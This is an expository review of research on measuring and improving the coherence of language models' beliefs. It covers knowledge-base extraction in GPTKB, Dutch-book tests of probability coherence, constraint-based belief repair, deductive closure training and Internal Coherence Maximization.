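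| Run | Model | Triples | Entities | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 |
| Version 1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | over $14,000 |
| Version 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 |

The first run took 27 hours and the latest took 70 days. Much of the extra work in version 2.0 goes into identifying what each name refers to. Earlier versions treated everything with the same name as one entity, so they grouped facts about the city of Munich with facts about the film *Munich*. Version 2.0 gives every entity a number and a short description. When a new triple mentions Munich, the system retrieves the five known entities with the most similar names. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, reads their descriptions and the triple, then picks one of them, marks the entity as new, or abstains.

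Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases in which the system had matched a mention to an entity of the same name, and 98 were right. Of 100 matches between different names, 91 were right. Identifying entities by name alone would have given the eurozone 365 members. Version 2.0 lists 30, and the correct number is 21.

### How accurate the facts are, and how well they agree

People checked 200 random triples from version 2.0 against the web and judged 94.5 percent true and 2 percent false, with the rest in between. For version 1.5, Ghosh and colleagues reported that only 75 percent were true. The two figures are not comparable, because a language model judged the older triples and did not have descriptions of their subjects. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report that an automatic judge rated 92.8 percent of the new triples true when it saw the descriptions and 80 percent when it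 did not. Better judging conditions could therefore account for much of the apparent improvement.

We can learn little about misconceptions even from the 94.5 percent figure, because the most frequent relations in version 1.5 include a person's occupation, a place's country and a work's genre, and few popular myths concern those. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples that they could not verify, and 32 of them had a real subject but the wrong object, usually a related one. One triple listed William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district.

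Checking triples one at a time also cannot show whether they agree with each other. Marriage and sibling relations hold in both directions, but version 1.5 records both directions for only 16 percent of marriages and 23 percent of sibling relations. To find out whether the other halves were missing only because the system had not prompted for them, Ghosh and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 marriages. It gave the right spouse 9 times, gave no answer 13 times, and made up an answer in the other 78 cases. Other faults come from using one name for two things. Eliza Hamilton enters the database as a character in the musical *Hamilton* and later turns into the historical person, and the relation "children" sometimes has a person as its object and sometimes a number.

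*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool, released in November, that lets anyone write out a model's beliefs on a chosen topic. With a budget of $30, GPT-6-Luna produced a collection about San Francisco that wrongly places the Transamerica Pyramid's two wings near its base instead of near the top. The open model Gemma 4 produced 63,900 facts about the city when prompted in Spanish and 51,200 when prompted in English. Some runs never finish because the model keeps producing near-duplicate names. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) acknowledges that any such collection is a lower bound on what the model knows, since another prompt might bring out more.

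A triple also doesn't record how probable the model considers a claim. A near-certain claim and a guess are stored the same way, so this kind of database can reveal direct contradictions but not inconsistent probabilities.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. Someone who used these probabilities as fair prices would pay $0.70 for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains and $0.50 for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and exactly one returns $1, so the buyer loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them, so we can test a model's probabilities for coherence without knowing the right answers.

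*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that language models would be open to Dutch books because of the way they handle negation. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured this in fifteen models, among them Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their measure is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee with bets totalling one unit:

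$$\ell_\infty(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, and $b_i$ is the trader's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. In the rain example, the trader's best strategy is to bet half a unit against each event, for a sure profit of 0.10. This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent, since lowering each by 0.10, to 0.6 and 0.4, would remove the Dutch book.

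The researchers gave the models 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would lie within certain ranges. Four basic ranges can be combined into 14 events, and they asked about each in a separate session. One set of answers gave 0.4000 for a moderate fall, 0.3833 for a moderate rise and 0.8167 for either. The first two add up to 0.7833, so a trader who spreads one unit over the three bets gains 0.011.

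Across the fifteen models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Giving 0.7 to both rain and no rain would be about as incoherent as Mistral's result. More coherent models tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. A more capable model may do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that coherence improves forecasts.

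Random variation does not explain the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions. Wording had a larger effect. Irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability is around 70 percent, raised the profit as much as tenfold, and giving the model a forecasting procedure also raised it. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt brought the profit almost to zero. The model can evidently make its answers agree when it gives them together, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning models mostly obey the laws of probability within a single dialogue.

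However, no prompt could hold all the questions a world model has to answer, and incoherence by this measure can only stay the same or rise as researchers add events. It rose when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two stocks or several days. They tested only stock returns, so the figures may differ for history or medicine.

### One question, two wordings

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that even a perfect imitator can be incoherent, and that a trader can profit from this by asking it one question in two styles. Suppose half the authors in a corpus assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it wrote 80 percent of the casual text and 20 percent of the formal text. A perfect imitator assigns the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is casual and 0.2 when it is formal. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. A trader who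 buys it at 0.2 and sells it at 0.8 gains 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. A larger model or more data would not help, since the imitation is already perfect.

Dragonevskiy accepts that the imitator is being reasonable, since style is evidence about who is writing, but argues that a user's choice of wording is no evidence about the fact. A system that answers questions about the world should therefore give both wordings the same probability, and the training loss never compares them.

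Dragonevskiy measured the effect in four small open models, asking the same questions in Russian with yes-or-no answers and in English with true-or-false answers. Within a single format, the median profit was at most 0.024, below the 0.05 threshold Dragonevskiy had set in advance for abandoning the project. Bets across the two formats earned more, averaging 0.151 against the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 0.021 against the 3-billion version and 0.064 against the 7-billion version, so profit did not fall steadily as model size increased.

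The 7-billion-parameter model was incoherent mainly on subjects where its answers were less accurate. When Dragonevskiy compared claims with their negations and paraphrases, the median profit was zero for capital cities but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers, out of a maximum of 0.5. A profit of zero is only weak evidence of accuracy, because the model was close to certain of almost every answer, and a model that is always certain can be coherent even if many of its answers are wrong.

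Newer and much larger models also change their stated beliefs with the context. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) surveyed eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, about 119 positions on topics such as human nature and the source of morality. A 171-word prompt with a contemplative outlook shifted the models' answers on more than half of the positions. Some of this is surely role-play, but anyone extracting a model's beliefs must then decide which role, if any, expresses them.

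### Choosing which beliefs to give up

A contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which belief to drop. BeliefBank (2021), ConCoRD (2022) and REFLEX (2023) all treat that choice as an optimisation problem. They weight a model's statements by its confidence in each, and also give weights to constraints such as "if this is true, that must be true". A solver then looks for the assignment of true and false that minimises the total weight of the beliefs it overrides and the constraints it violates. BeliefBank uses constraints that people supply, ConCoRD gets them from a separate model trained to recognise entailment and contradiction, and REFLEX builds a graph of statements that support or oppose each answer.

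Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "whales are fish", 0.9 to "whales feed their young on milk" and 0.6 to "whales are mammals". Each is above one half, so a reader who judged the statements separately would accept all three. But an animal that feeds its young on milk is a mammal, and no fish is a mammal. If these two constraints are strict, only four of the eight true-or-false assignments remain, and the best is the one with the highest product of probabilities. For example, rejecting the first statement and accepting the other two scores $0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.162$. The last column gives the scores for a second model, whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

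| Fish | Milk | Mammals | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.162 | 0.036 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.028 | 0.144 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| No | No | No | 0.012 | 0.016 |

For the first model, the method corrects the mistake, even though the model had assigned a probability above 50% to whales being fish. For the second, it drops two true beliefs and keeps a false one. Both results are perfectly consistent, and the two cases have the same constraints and differ only in the model's initial confidence.

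When the constraints have finite weights, the solver may also leave a contradiction in place. Overriding the first model's belief about fish adds a penalty of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, so if the rule that no fish is a mammal had a weight of only 0.5, breaking the rule would add a smaller penalty.

Three statements have eight possible combinations of true and false, and thirty have more than a billion. Good solvers avoid trying them all, but checking a large set of beliefs for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In practice, these methods repair small groups of related statements.

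### Training on the repaired beliefs

Repairs made at answer time leave the model unchanged. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model on the repairs. Llama-2-7B wrote some claims, then wrote further claims that the first ones implied or contradicted. The researchers chose the most probable consistent assignment of true or false to the claims, as in the whale example, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

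On CREAK, a set of true and false claims about well-known entities, accuracy rose from 71.7 to 83.5 percent without any outside labels. Consistency explains only part of this gain, since training on the model's initial claims alone, without implications or contradictions, gave 80.0 percent. Adding the implications and contradictions without checking them for consistency gave 77.5 percent. These averages over three runs vary by several points, so the check probably helped, but it is uncertain by how much. Applying the repairs at answer time, as ConCoRD and REFLEX do, rather than through training, gave 77.7 percent.

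The researchers also used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. Before training, the model accepted both claims in 34.4 percent of pairs. Training on implications and contradictions reduced this to 19.2 percent, and training on contradictions alone reduced it to 12.0 percent. The model trained on contradictions alone was more consistent but no more accurate than the one trained on both (72.0 against 73.0 percent).

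Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method raises the probability of the right answer under two conditions. The model's own related answers must be right with probability at least $p^*$, and giving the model a correct one must multiply the probability of the right answer by at least $1/p^*$ on average. If $p^* = 0.8$, a 40 percent chance of answering correctly must rise to at least 50 percent when the model is given a correct related answer. The guarantee fails on subjects the model gets mostly wrong. If $p^*$ is only 0.3, for example, the same 40 percent would have to rise above 100 percent, which is impossible.

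The method can also start from statements that people supply, whether or not they are true. In one experiment, the researchers taught the model ten invented changes to the facts and asked questions that depended on them. After ordinary fine-tuning on the changes, the model gave answers that followed from them 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 30.0 percent when it was also trained on their implications. With 1,000 changes, the figures were 4.1 and 15.4 percent. This is useful for updating a model, but if a supplied statement is false, the method trains the model's other beliefs to agree with it.

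Fine-tuning can also produce one-way facts, like the one-way marriages in GPTKB. After fine-tuning on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, the model could name the parent 95.3 percent of the time but, given the parent, could name the child only 2.2 percent of the time. Deductive closure training raised accuracy on naming the child to 48.3 percent and lowered accuracy on naming the parent to 87.9 percent. On descriptions of people, accuracy on the reversed questions improved much less, from 3.7 to 10.7 percent in one direction and from 3.0 to 15.7 percent in the other.

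### Labels that predict one another

Logic links only some statements, whereas a model's general sense of what belongs together links many more. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, relies mainly on the latter. Given a set $D$ of unlabelled examples, such as answers that may be right or wrong, it looks for the labels $y_i$ that maximise

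$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well a pre-trained model can predict each label from all the others, $I$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. If the labels of 100 claims follow one idea the model has learned, it might predict each label with probability 0.9, and the sum would be about −10.5. For random labels, each predicted with probability 0.5, the sum would be about −69.3.

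The search begins with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label that the model predicts from the others and repairs any contradictions. It always keeps the change if the score improves. Otherwise chance decides, and a larger drop in the score makes rejection more likely. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the finished labels. Accuracy was close to that of training on true labels and far above that of contrast-consistent search, the probing method that uses only logical consistency:

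| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (true labels) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Solutions to maths problems | 78.1% (true labels) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

The TruthfulQA result matters most here because many people answer that benchmark's questions wrong. It suggests that a base model can separate truth from popular error without being told which is which. The model's knowledge of the word "true" also helps it avoid swapping the "true" and "false" labels, which can happen with methods that use consistency alone. Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

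The TruthfulQA results should be read with caution because surface features alone pick out many of the true answers in the two-choice version, and labels that followed such features would predict one another well. The benchmark also dates from 2021, so its answers may have been in the model's pre-training data. Wen and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama, though the method also worked on new data for training a Claude assistant, where contamination was not a concern.

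Logic contributes little to ICM. Its only logical rule for TruthfulQA is that two different answers to a question cannot both be true, and removing the rule made the results only moderately worse. On the task of comparing replies, however, without such a rule the search nearly always gave every example the same label.

ICM fails when the model would not naturally use the desired idea. Wen and colleagues built a set of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. This also limits its use for finding truth. If a model's most natural reading of "true" in some subject is "what informed people say", labels that follow that reading will predict one another very well, and the score will not favor true labels over them.

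*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Labels are coherent if a pre-trained model can describe them briefly, so choosing coherent labels favours simple hypotheses, much as a Bayesian prior does. But the model learns this prior by predicting text, so the prior can be biased towards a myth that the text repeats.

### When coherence makes answers more accurate

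Dragonevskiy extends a known theorem to show that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent values lowers their total squared error in every possible state of the world. In the rain example, 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4. If it rains, the error falls from $0.3^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.34$ to $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$. If it doesn't, the error falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The improvement is small, 0.02 in either case, and the forecaster knows no more about the weather than before.

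This correction may not increase the number of right answers. Dragonevskiy applied it to a small model's probabilities for real facts. Reconciling claims with their negations raised accuracy from 52.7 to 61.2 percent, but reconciling paraphrases lowered it from 50.0 to 46.8 percent. If the model answers one wording correctly and the other incorrectly but with more confidence, the compromise is wrong for both.

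Dragonevskiy also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make against it. In the first experiment, the median profit from bets on claims and their negations fell from 0.331 with ordinary training to 0.003. But accuracy on new facts was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.2 percent without the penalty, and two of the four runs collapsed. A model can avoid every loss by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, or by giving confident, mutually consistent answers unrelated to the truth, and both happened.

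A second version added a penalty for errors on statements whose truth was known. The profit stayed near zero and most runs remained stable. Qwen's accuracy was 84.8 percent, compared with 83.2 percent for ordinary training, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Both Qwen versions started at 55.3 percent, so nearly all of their improvement came from training on labelled facts. The difference between the second version and ordinary training was larger in Phi-3.5, a model from another family, at 82.2 percent against 77.6 percent.

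Coherence helps when a model is more confident in its true beliefs than in the false ones that conflict with them, as in the first whale example. Deductive closure training probably benefited from this on CREAK, where the model already classified most claims correctly. Coherence doesn't help correct a mistake that fits everything else the model believes. As Dragonevskiy points out, nobody can make a Dutch book against a flat-earther whose beliefs all agree with one another, and this kind of training gets knowledge only from statements that someone has already established as true.
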